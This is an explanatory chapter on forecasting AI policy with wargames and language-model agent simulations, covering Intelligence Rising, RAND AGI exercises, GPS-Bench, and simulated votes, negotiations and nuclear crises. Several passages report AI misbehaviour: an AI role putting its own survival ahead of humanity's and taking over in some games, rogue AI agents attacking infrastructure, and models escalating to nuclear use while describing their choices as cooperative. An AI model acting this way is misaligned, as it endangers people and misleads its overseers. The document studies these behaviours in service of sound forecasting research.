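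Most wargames are played only once. If a crisis could end in four ways, with chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a single game would show the most likely ending only 40 percent of the time. Rubel describes a class game in which a small fleet beat a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, a run with odds of about 3 in 10,000. Running many different games doesn't solve the problem, because their goals and rules differ. One military organisation tried to combine results from many games by giving more weight to whatever came up most often, but it was in effect counting the comments of senior experts, and the same people kept attending the games.

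### Games as research on decisions

Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) that games let researchers study how people make decisions in situations that are rare, secret or still in the future. There have been few nuclear crises to study, for example, and no superintelligence crises. Researchers can run their own games or analyse records of old ones.

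Schneider's cyber game illustrates the advantages of wargames over surveys. Teams spent up to three hours arguing about a detailed situation, as a real cabinet might. Their written plans and surveys recorded why they had chosen each action, so the researchers could check whether fear had made anyone fire first, which a regression on historical wars could hardly show. No team's plan gave fear of hacking as its reason for using nuclear weapons.

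The argument is convincing for research on reasons and reactions, if researchers repeat the game and vary one thing at a time. It doesn't show that the results predict events. Players may give sincere reasons in a game and still choose differently when their jobs, money or lives depend on the decision.

Wargames are mainly useful to forecasters for finding options and reactions that nobody had listed, and a single game can be enough to reveal one. For example, players acting out a suspension under the FRONTIER Act might have the developer hand the model to a foreign partner before the order takes effect. The forecaster can then survey people with relevant experience on how likely that is, or add the partner as a party in a bargaining model.

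Repeated games can also provide rough frequencies. If the developer moves the model abroad in 6 of 20 games, the forecaster should take that possibility seriously, but adjust the 30 percent towards the record of how companies have responded to comparable orders, such as product recalls or export bans. Rerunning the 20 games with a shorter notice period would show whether the length of notice, which the drafters of a bill can change, makes a difference.

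## Intelligence Rising: role-play about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a wargame in which players lead governments and technology companies through ten years or more of AI development in an afternoon. Its designers have run it at leading AI laboratories and for PhD students, and have published lessons for policymakers from 43 games. Some of these lessons cover questions of interest to forecasters, such as whether companies neglect safety in a race and when rivals cooperate.

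### From free-form play to fixed rules

The game began in July 2017 as a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of the three was Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox developed the idea over the next two years.

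*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the early games, players chose their own roles and could try anything. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes using a random number. In one game, three players led the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

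These stories differed so much that the designers found it hard to identify patterns. In 2019 they held a five-day workshop and wrote a more structured game with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. The companies have since changed, and by early 2025 the usual four teams could include OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

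Each turn now represents two years. In each turn, every team chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, such as passing a law or spying on a rival. It also divides its research effort among the projects on a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances depend on which. All teams commit to their choices without seeing the others', and the facilitator then resolves them all at once.

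Dice determine whether research succeeds. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent assigned to a project. A project that needed at least one six, for example, would have a 17 percent chance of success with one die and a 67 percent chance with six. For policy actions, the facilitator also considers each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A game typically continues until someone develops "radically transformative AI", which the designers define as AI that changes most of life in a practically irreversible way.

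### What the lessons rest on

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws its lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Its main evidence is the judgment of three senior facilitators, who answered structured questions from a specialist in eliciting opinions. All three had helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper. The researchers had forms for only 17 of the games.

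The facilitators considered which storylines and strategies recurred, what policymakers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, and how running the game had changed their own views. Only the first question is strictly about what happened in play, so answers to the other two could draw on anything the facilitators knew or believed about AI.

They reported that technology companies in the games generally end up racing. The companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams do reach international agreements, but these are often fragile.

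Avin and colleagues had already reported that cooperation on safety was easier to achieve if players were inclined to cooperate, if they started early and kept extending their agreements, or if they saw a common threat, such as a major accident or a dangerous technology nearing completion. Players who saw such a threat sometimes forgave earlier espionage and sabotage.

These observations come from people who have watched more of these games than anyone else. Nobody can score them as forecasts, because words such as "generally" and "sometimes" don't give a probability and none of the patterns has a date. To turn them into forecasts, someone would have to define a "race" in advance, count how many games had one by a given game year, and compare that share with what real companies did.

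The game's purpose also makes it a poor guide to how likely different outcomes are. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" as one of the game's aims. In the version of their paper published in *Futures* in 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". Letting players experience a disaster and discuss it afterwards is useful for teaching, but forecasting requires disasters to occur in the game as often as they would in reality. In the free-form games, the designers even suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

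Avin and colleagues cite research by Green and Armstrong as evidence that role-play is a good way to forecast. But each of Green's groups settled a single dispute, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising has five to seven turns, each starting from the results of the one before. An unrealistic decision in the second turn therefore affects every later turn.

### Players or rules?

A pattern that appears in most of the 43 games may come from the players or from rules that all the games share, and playing more games under the same rules can't show which. Gruetzemacher and colleagues help readers judge by listing 12 patterns, each with the game mechanic behind it.

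In Intelligence Rising, the lesson that cooperation reduces catastrophic risk largely follows from the safety rule. Each team rolls dice separately to find out whether its AI is safe. If each roll carried a 20 percent chance of disaster (the real odds may differ) and all four teams built transformative AI, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If they pooled their work in one project and rolled once, it would be 20 percent. Teams that cooperate in this way will therefore do better on average, whoever is playing.

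The rule may still describe the world well, but it treats the four risks as independent. If all the companies train their models in similar ways, a flaw in one model probably exists in the others too. In the extreme case, four projects would be no more dangerous than one, and merging them would make no one safer. A race could also leave each team less time for safety work, which would make cooperation more valuable than the rule implies. Players can't discover which of these is true by playing, because the designers' assumption is built into the dice rolls.

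The players do influence whether they reach a deal, but the safety rule may too, since frequent disasters give them a stronger reason to negotiate. The designers could test this by randomly assigning ten groups to roll separately and ten to share a single roll, much as the SIGNAL researchers varied the weapons in their nuclear game. If both sets of groups made about as many deals, that would suggest the safety rule has little effect on whether players reach one.

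The table applies the same question to other patterns. The last column is a judgment based on the published rules.

| Pattern | Relevant rule | Where it probably comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act | Rules |
| Players keep pursuing more advanced AI | Every turn, teams receive talent to spend on research or products | Both |
| Agreements break down | An optional check for whether a party defects | Both |
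| A change of power in the US alters the race | Dice decide elections | Timing from the rules, reaction from the players |
| Agreements are easier when they start early or follow an accident | No rule that clearly produces this | Mostly players |
| Governments that fall behind use force | Players can propose any policy action | Mostly players |

The race between companies is therefore weak evidence that real companies would race, however often it appears in the game. The military attacks are more informative, because no rule required anyone to attack. But Rubel observed that players in wargames tend to be more aggressive than real commanders. A player who has only two actions and a few minutes to stop a rival may also find force unusually attractive.

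The team behind AI 2027 runs an exercise with a similar problem. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round stood for a few months. AI advanced at the pace set out in the scenario. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's. If half of such games end in an AI takeover, that partly reflects the odds on the dice. The exercise also can't provide independent support for AI 2027, because it uses the scenario's pace and the team drew on tabletop exercises when writing the scenario.

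### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, by contrast, the organisers write the crisis in advance and players decide only how to respond. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and wrote that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness."

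*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games. Ten to 16 people play the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

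RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Their advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly.

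This finding came from the players, although the organisers chose a scenario with an unknown attacker. The lists of missing capabilities and plans are less surprising, because the organisers set out to collect them. The organisers also offered players ready-made courses of action, which varied slightly between runs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on another scenario, is more useful for modelling the actors. It summarises six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding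 with China. A bargaining model that gives the White House a single position would hide this division. A modeller could run the calculation once with each group's position and see how much the outcome changes.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant European exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, the numbers needed to run it, so pressure on FlowGPT's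 developer could no longer solve the problem.

The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. The same conflict could affect the use of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, since the Secretary of Commerce might have to suspend a model made by a company that supplies the Pentagon. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a government will use such a power whenever the legal conditions are met.

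### Comparing the games with later events

Looking back, Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought their game had captured the fast pace of AI progress but missed the importance of startups such as OpenAI. The designers had built in the fast pace, however, so it was not a result of the players' decisions. Avin and colleagues explained in 2019 that they sped up the timeline partly to make the game more engaging and dramatic, and partly because it would be important to prepare decision-makers if AI did advance quickly. The designers may deserve credit for that choice. They also chose which companies to include, and left out one that turned out to be central to the race.

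The pattern about American politics is closer to a prediction. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". President Trump had already returned to office by then, so this was not an advance forecast. The pattern would also fit an administration that tightened safety rules as well as one that relaxed them.

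RAND's scenarios had dates, but failing to come true doesn't count against them. Smith and colleagues set the robot insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened then, but it was only a premise for discussion, like the Chinese programme in Two Moonshots. A fair test would have to wait for a similar crisis. If a major cyberattack of unknown origin occurred, one could check whether officials delayed their response to China until they knew who was responsible.

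Organisers could collect scorable forecasts with very little extra work. According to CSER, participants in Intelligence Rising already complete surveys before and after the exercise. Adding a few dated questions to both surveys, such as whether Congress will pass a law on frontier AI by the end of 2027, would show whether an afternoon of play makes people's forecasts more accurate or only shifts them towards more dramatic outcomes.

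## Language models playing stakeholders and states

Assembling human players takes time and money, so few organisers repeat a game often enough to learn how frequently each ending occurs. A language model can play the same dispute hundreds of times overnight. The researcher writes a prompt for each party, describing what it wants and what it knows, and a separate copy of the model, usually called an agent, answers for that party. The agents take turns making offers or sending messages, and a fixed rule or another model classifies the ending. The researcher can then change one sentence of a prompt and rerun the games to get a conditional forecast at almost no extra cost.

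Running a simulation many times reduces only random error. Ten sessions with people give only a rough probability. If 350 of 500 simulated groups agree on a law, the share among a very large number of groups is probably between 66 and 74 percent. But this range describes how often the model's agents would agree, not how often people would. If the model plays the White House as more stubborn than it is, all 500 runs contain the same mistake, and the forecast is wrong despite its narrow range. Researchers therefore have to check simulations against real events, or at least against people playing the same game.

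### One forecaster or many agents

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench partly to test whether simulating the actors improves a forecast. It contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents. For each one, a model can predict which of 34 kinds of actor, such as insurers or state legislatures, the measure will affect, and whether each will gain or lose.

The researchers gave a model the same information in different ways. In a joint forecast, the model sees the measure and all the actors at once and answers for all of them. In the separate version, each agent answers only for its own actor. In another version, the agents then read each other's answers and revise their own once.

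The table shows how well each approach predicted gains and losses for measures from 2024 onwards. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying winners and identifying losers. Always giving the more common answer scores 0.39.

| Approach | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
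| Separate agents, one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The joint forecast scored highest with all three models. Letting the agents exchange messages for three rounds raised their score to 0.70, still below the best joint forecast. Each agent answers once at the start and twice in every round, so a measure that affects five actors takes 35 calls to the model instead of one.

Separate agents probably do worse because gains and losses are relative. A rule that restricts online platforms helps consumers and regulators, which is easier to see when all the actors are considered together. Agents asked only about themselves also greatly overestimate how often measures affect them. On average, a measure affects about five of the 34 actors.

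Giving the separate agents richer descriptions of what their actors want and fear raised their score from 0.64 to 0.70 with GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45 with DeepSeek. When the prompts also included 16 examples of how earlier measures had affected particular actors, all three models scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The joint forecast, with the same kind of examples but no rich descriptions, scored 0.76 or 0.77. The examples helped both approaches, but simulating the actors separately still did not improve accuracy.

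Predicting what each actor will do is harder. Le and colleagues asked models which of 15 public actions, such as lobbying, suing or complying, an actor would take in response to a measure. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.25, while always predicting compliance scored 0.12. A simulation that gets the parties' actions wrong this often can reach the right outcome only by luck or because the outcome doesn't depend on those actions.

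### What the agents said to each other

The agents' conversations show why talking helped so little. Le and colleagues simulated the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, introduced in October 2022. Over ten rounds, ten agents sent 270 messages trying to persuade one another, and none changed its position. Across a larger set of policy measures, 77 percent of messages went to agents that already agreed with the sender. This is not unrealistic, since real lobbyists also spend much of their time with allies, but an exchange in which no agent changes its position can't improve a forecast.

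In another version, 13 agents could propose joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. A forecaster who wants to know whether the United States and China will cooperate on AI could therefore get either answer by changing the wording. The agents' prompts also drew on AI 2027 and its follow-up, so these results don't independently support those scenarios.

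Some of the simulated coalitions resemble real events. For a 2024 US government programme that gives researchers access to AI computing power, the agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other. In reality, NVIDIA committed resources worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six firms that contributed separately, and they had no deal with each other.

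In an earlier system by the same team, agents gave a licence requirement for training frontier models an 8 percent chance of adoption in ordinary times and 82 percent after an attack on the power grid. The researchers label these figures as scenario estimates, not predictions. A lighter rule, which only required companies to report large training runs, also got 82 percent after the attack. The researchers published ten estimates, covering the two rules under five sets of conditions, but these take only five different values, all ending in 2 or 8. This suggests that the agents were choosing from a few habitual numbers rather than weighing each case finely.

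### Whether a law passes

As described earlier, the joint forecast scored 0.80 at predicting from the bill alone whether a measure becomes law, which was worse than the simple jurisdiction rule. The multi-agent score was contaminated, so it isn't evidence that agents do better.

For their main results, Le and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, so that the data could not include the measures in the test. This precaution was not fully effective, since the model got four out of six right when they asked it directly about outcomes from 2023 or later. Some of these may have been easy to guess, but a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got all six.

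The descriptions of the bills may also leak outcomes. The researchers removed words such as "enacted" and "vetoed", but they acknowledge that the summaries of most US bills still give away the outcome. In a stricter test on 329 US bills, the models saw only the title and jurisdiction. GPT-3.5 then had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, where predicting that every bill fails would score 0.50. Part of the drop from 0.80 is because a title gives a forecaster much less legitimate information, and the two tests also used different bills. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a current model could do.

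### Simulated votes in the European Parliament

Votes are a simpler test than negotiations because each politician makes one recorded choice. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier simulated 47 votes that the Parliament held in 2024. A model played each of 710 members in turn. The prompt gave the member's name, age, country, national party and European group, along with speeches from the debate in shuffled order, with the speakers' names and parties removed.

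The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to the more common votes. Because 77 percent of the votes were in favour, always predicting "for" scores 0.666. Kreutner and colleagues also tried a much stronger baseline, which used a model to judge whether each group's spokesperson had spoken for or against the proposal and assumed that the whole group would vote the same way. It scored between 0.755 and 0.762.

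The simulation beat the better speech-reading baseline by about 0.03, even though the baseline used the speaker's group, which the simulation's prompts omitted. But the simulation predicted 27,770 individual votes three times each, which took more than 80,000 model calls, while the baseline needed only a few hundred speeches. The extra accuracy probably adds little for someone who wants to know whether a law will pass.

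One of the 47 votes was on the EU AI Act. The simulation correctly predicted the majority position of six of the seven political groups, missing only Identity and Democracy, a far-right group that voted for the Act. Predicting that every group would vote in favour would also have been right for six groups, missing only the Left, which voted against. The simulation did predict the Left's opposition, but one vote is too little to show that it modelled the groups' politics accurately. Kreutner and colleagues also note that votes on similar proposals may be in the training data.

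The errors were systematic. The model almost never predicted abstentions, and it was least accurate for groups on the far left and far right. Without a role, it voted for 43 of 47 proposals. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, the simulated votes of centrist members mostly stayed the same, while those of members on the political edges changed more often. The model seems to play a role less consistently when the role is far from its own default views, so the agents playing opponents of regulation might be the least reliable in a simulation of the FRONTIER Act.

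These speeches also come from just before the final vote, when the text is already settled. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the content of agreements instead. One of the colleagues was Robert Thomson, who helped lead the study of EU laws described earlier. They took the manifestos of pairs of parties that formed governments in six European countries between 2011 and 2013. Agents playing the parties negotiated over each manifesto statement, and the forecast was whether the coalition agreement would include it fully, partly or not at all.

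Moghimifar and colleagues call their results reasonable but say the complexity of the talks makes outcomes hard to predict. Always answering "partly" would be right for about 45 percent of the roughly 18,800 statements, so a method would have to beat that comfortably. GPT-4, rather than people, labelled which statements had made it into the agreements. The coalitions were also years old, so the models' training data may have included their outcomes.

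### Negotiations that almost never end in agreement

In real negotiations, the parties' choices affect each other over many turns, so small errors can accumulate. Andric (2026) tested this in *Diversity Without Fidelity* with simulations based on negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency asks the affected parties to negotiate a rule before adopting one. In one of the three cases, a financial regulator and four other parties argue over limits on banks' trading. In another, a grid authority negotiates with manufacturers, data-centre operators, utilities and essential services over who loses power first in an emergency.

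Five agents negotiate for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-proposal or leaves, and briefly explains its choice. All the agents know that the authority will decide anything they leave unresolved. A fixed rule, rather than a model, then classifies how the negotiation ended from the agents' recorded actions.

Andric ran four families of models, and 314 of the 315 runs in which the agents kept no structured notes ended without agreement. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through the problem privately before answering, made no difference, and none of those 135 runs ended in agreement. Real negotiated rulemakings reach full consensus in about a third of proceedings. Andric's test for agreement was looser than full consensus, since it also counted a compromise if at least two parties kept making concessions near the end.

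### Why varied dialogue hid the problem

Some of the failures would be obvious to anyone who read a few transcripts. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on all 225 of its turns in each case.

DeepSeek with reasoning looked much better. In the electricity case, its agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs. They formed partial alliances, traded exemptions and used a varied mix of moves, and no two runs followed the same path. But all 15 runs ended without agreement. In each one, some party was still rejecting a core demand in the final turns, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. A researcher who checked only whether the agents were flexible and behaved differently each time would still have approved the simulation.

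The usual checks miss this because they measure variety turn by turn, whereas an agreement depends on several parties committing at the same time near the end. Agents can explore many positions without ever committing together. Before reading any dialogue, a forecaster should therefore check how often each ending occurs and compare that with the record of similar negotiations.

Andric found that agents reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs when they wrote their own short private notes under five headings, including their own concessions, the other parties' concessions and the open issues. A larger output limit, general-purpose notes, free private thinking and a ready-made summary of who had softened did not help.

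With notes, though, the agents agreed unrealistically often, while the human rate of agreement lies between the results with and without notes. Gemini's agents agreed in 43 of 45 runs with notes and in none of 90 without them, and nearly all the agreements were compromises rather than full consensus. A forecaster using the same model on the same disputes would therefore estimate the probability of agreement at either 96 or 0 percent, depending on whether the agents were told to take notes.

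One objection is that holding out may be sensible, since the authority decides in the end and there is no penalty for failing to agree. Andric replaced the models with simple programs that followed textbook bargaining strategies. Programs that gradually conceded as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs, while those that never conceded, or conceded only after someone else had, never agreed. Agreement was therefore possible under the rules, but the successful programs were designed to concede, and people might not have done so. The best test would be to have people play these cases, which Andric did not do.

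### Small changes to a prompt

Other simulations are just as sensitive to details that look minor. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, each instructed to maximise its own group's payoff. One representative could ask for a particular plan, but only another, the proposer, could choose which plan to put to the vote. If any of the three voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

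In one game, the fallback paid the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, which was better for everyone. The proposer instead offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so everyone received the fallback. The proposer had ignored a plan that paid 57, 47 and 50, which was better for everyone than the fallback and better for the proposer's own group than the requested plan.

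Ali then showed some proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, which they could have worked out from the payoffs they already had. Over 60 games, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31. This only matched chance, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have put such a plan to a vote about half the time. Always offering the requested plan would have put one to a vote in all 60 games.

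The voting rule also mattered in earlier games with GPT-4.1, where majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense, and unanimity passed only two. Theory predicts this difference, and a simulation may be more trustworthy for comparing voting rules than for estimating the overall rate of agreement. But the missed deals in Ali's main experiment came from a proposer that overlooked an available compromise. If a simulation of the final talks on the FRONTIER Act broke down, a forecaster would need to check whether the parties' interests conflicted or an agent had failed to do the arithmetic.

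### Simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated in wargames between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and more easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Later studies use newer models, but many have no human players for comparison.

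Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

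The models often used nuclear weapons on the battlefield (tactical use). Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with and without deadlines had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story.

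No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of all actions. Never conceding would be a serious flaw in a forecasting tool, because many real disputes end when one side gives way. In Kesten Green's Water Dispute, nine of ten groups of human players correctly had Syria release more water to Iraq, which agents that never concede could not have done.

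The format may explain part of the violence, because every game had a winner. People also used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games of SIGNAL, in which they competed for points. The figures were much lower in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models recommended one action in each of 76 written escalation scenarios, with different countries in the deciding role. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent, and no model recommended using them in more than 1.9 percent of its answers.

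GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in only about 26 percent of games, compared with the 64 percent Payne observed. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that competing against an opponent over many turns makes the same model far more extreme than a single question does. Neither study's figure can serve as a forecast of what a government would do.

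Repeating the question often changed the answer. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, with the answer options in a random order, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A forecaster can run a simulation many times and report the frequencies, but a single run is almost useless. The answers also depended on the country. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect a real difference between governments or a stereotype in the training data, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would show which.

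*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of university students who played the same roles in four exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models were therefore no better than chance at predicting what the students would do.

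Part of this drop occurs because the wildfire exercise, in which models and students agreed most, had only one round and so is missing from the second-round figures. Only one group of students played each role, so we don't know how often two groups of people would agree, and it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the models. The students were also playing a game, so matching them would not show that a model can predict governments. Solopova and colleagues also found that the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation even as they escalated from one round to the next, so their explanations make them look more peaceful than their actions do.

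### Asking the model directly

The simplest alternative to simulating actors is to give a language model the question and the relevant news and ask for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between people and bots that answer its questions automatically. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

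This raises the standard for simulations. Beating a rule such as "nothing changes" is no longer enough if the same model, asked directly, answers as well as a professional. Among these studies, GPS-Bench comes closest to comparing a simulation with a direct question. It tested joint forecasts and separate agents on the same evidence, and the joint forecasts did better. Andric and Payne used invented disputes, so neither method can be checked against a real outcome.

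Newer models might play their roles better than those in GPS-Bench, but they would also give better direct forecasts, so the gap between the two methods could widen or narrow. A tie on Metaculus doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI laws, for which there are few past cases. A probability alone doesn't show what could change the outcome, though a forecaster can partly make up for this by asking the model conditional questions, such as how likely the FRONTIER Act is to pass if the President endorses it.

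Simulated agents can still suggest possibilities that a forecaster hasn't considered, as players in a wargame can. In the simulation of the chip export controls, the agent for American chipmakers offered the government data on China's progress in replacing American chips, in return for legal protection for chips that met the rules. The forecaster can look for evidence that companies have made such offers before and then ask about the possibility directly, regardless of how often the agents make the offer.

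Le and colleagues have set aside 68 predictions until Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027, and these will provide a cleaner but small test. If those measures pass at the usual rate of 2.5 percent, only about two will become law, and those few will determine half of the balanced accuracy score. To compare agents with a direct forecast, the same model would have to make both predictions before that date, and showing which method is more accurate would probably take bills from several Congresses.

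## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: a worked bargaining forecast

Most of the tests so far did not involve AI laws. Working through a settled AI dispute shows what a forecaster would have to do to model one, and how many of the inputs are judgment calls. In December 2023, the European Union decided how strictly the AI Act, its main law on AI, would regulate companies that provide general-purpose models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council negotiated the text in three-way meetings called trilogues.

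Suppose a forecaster models the dispute on 5 December 2023, the day before the last trilogue, using only information available by then. Because we already know how the talks ended, the calculation below illustrates the method but does not test it.

### What each party wanted

On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted a position that put requirements for all "foundation models", the term then in use, in the law itself, regardless of risk. By late November, its negotiators were asking for less. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all providers, such as supplying technical information. They also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed "systemic risks", meaning risks to society as a whole.

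Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it drafted compromises and negotiated for the governments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out Spain's October plan. All providers would document and evaluate their models, and the most capable models would also undergo outside testing and independent audits. By 27 November, the presidency was telling the Parliament it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

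The text it sent to the governments the next day, the Council of the EU's note of 28 November 2023, went further. It proposed legal duties for all providers to evaluate and document their models and summarise the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hacking. They could show that they complied by following an approved code of practice.

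France, Germany and Italy had caused the retreat. On 18 November, they circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, and authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the code would bind only companies that signed up to it. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

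The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept stricter duties for the riskiest models but added codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. The other member states' positions are harder to determine. Fortune (2023) reported that some of them wanted the law to regulate these models, as the Parliament did, but did not say how many.

### From documents to a scale

The scale needs fixed points that the forecaster can recognise in a legal text.

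| Score | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; providers may follow voluntary codes |
| 20 | A code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches |
| 40 | Documentation by all providers; codes cover everything else |
| 60 | Documentation by all providers, and risk duties for the most capable models that companies can meet through a code |
| 80 | The same, plus compulsory outside testing and audits for the most capable models |
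| 100 | Binding risk duties for all providers, however capable the model |

The joint paper scores 20 and the presidency's text of 28 November scores 60. The Commission gets 50, because its compromise resembled the presidency's text but did not mention sanctions. The Parliament's June position would score 100, but its demands in late November were closer to 80. The other states get 70, halfway between the presidency's October plan and its November text, but this score is little better than a guess.

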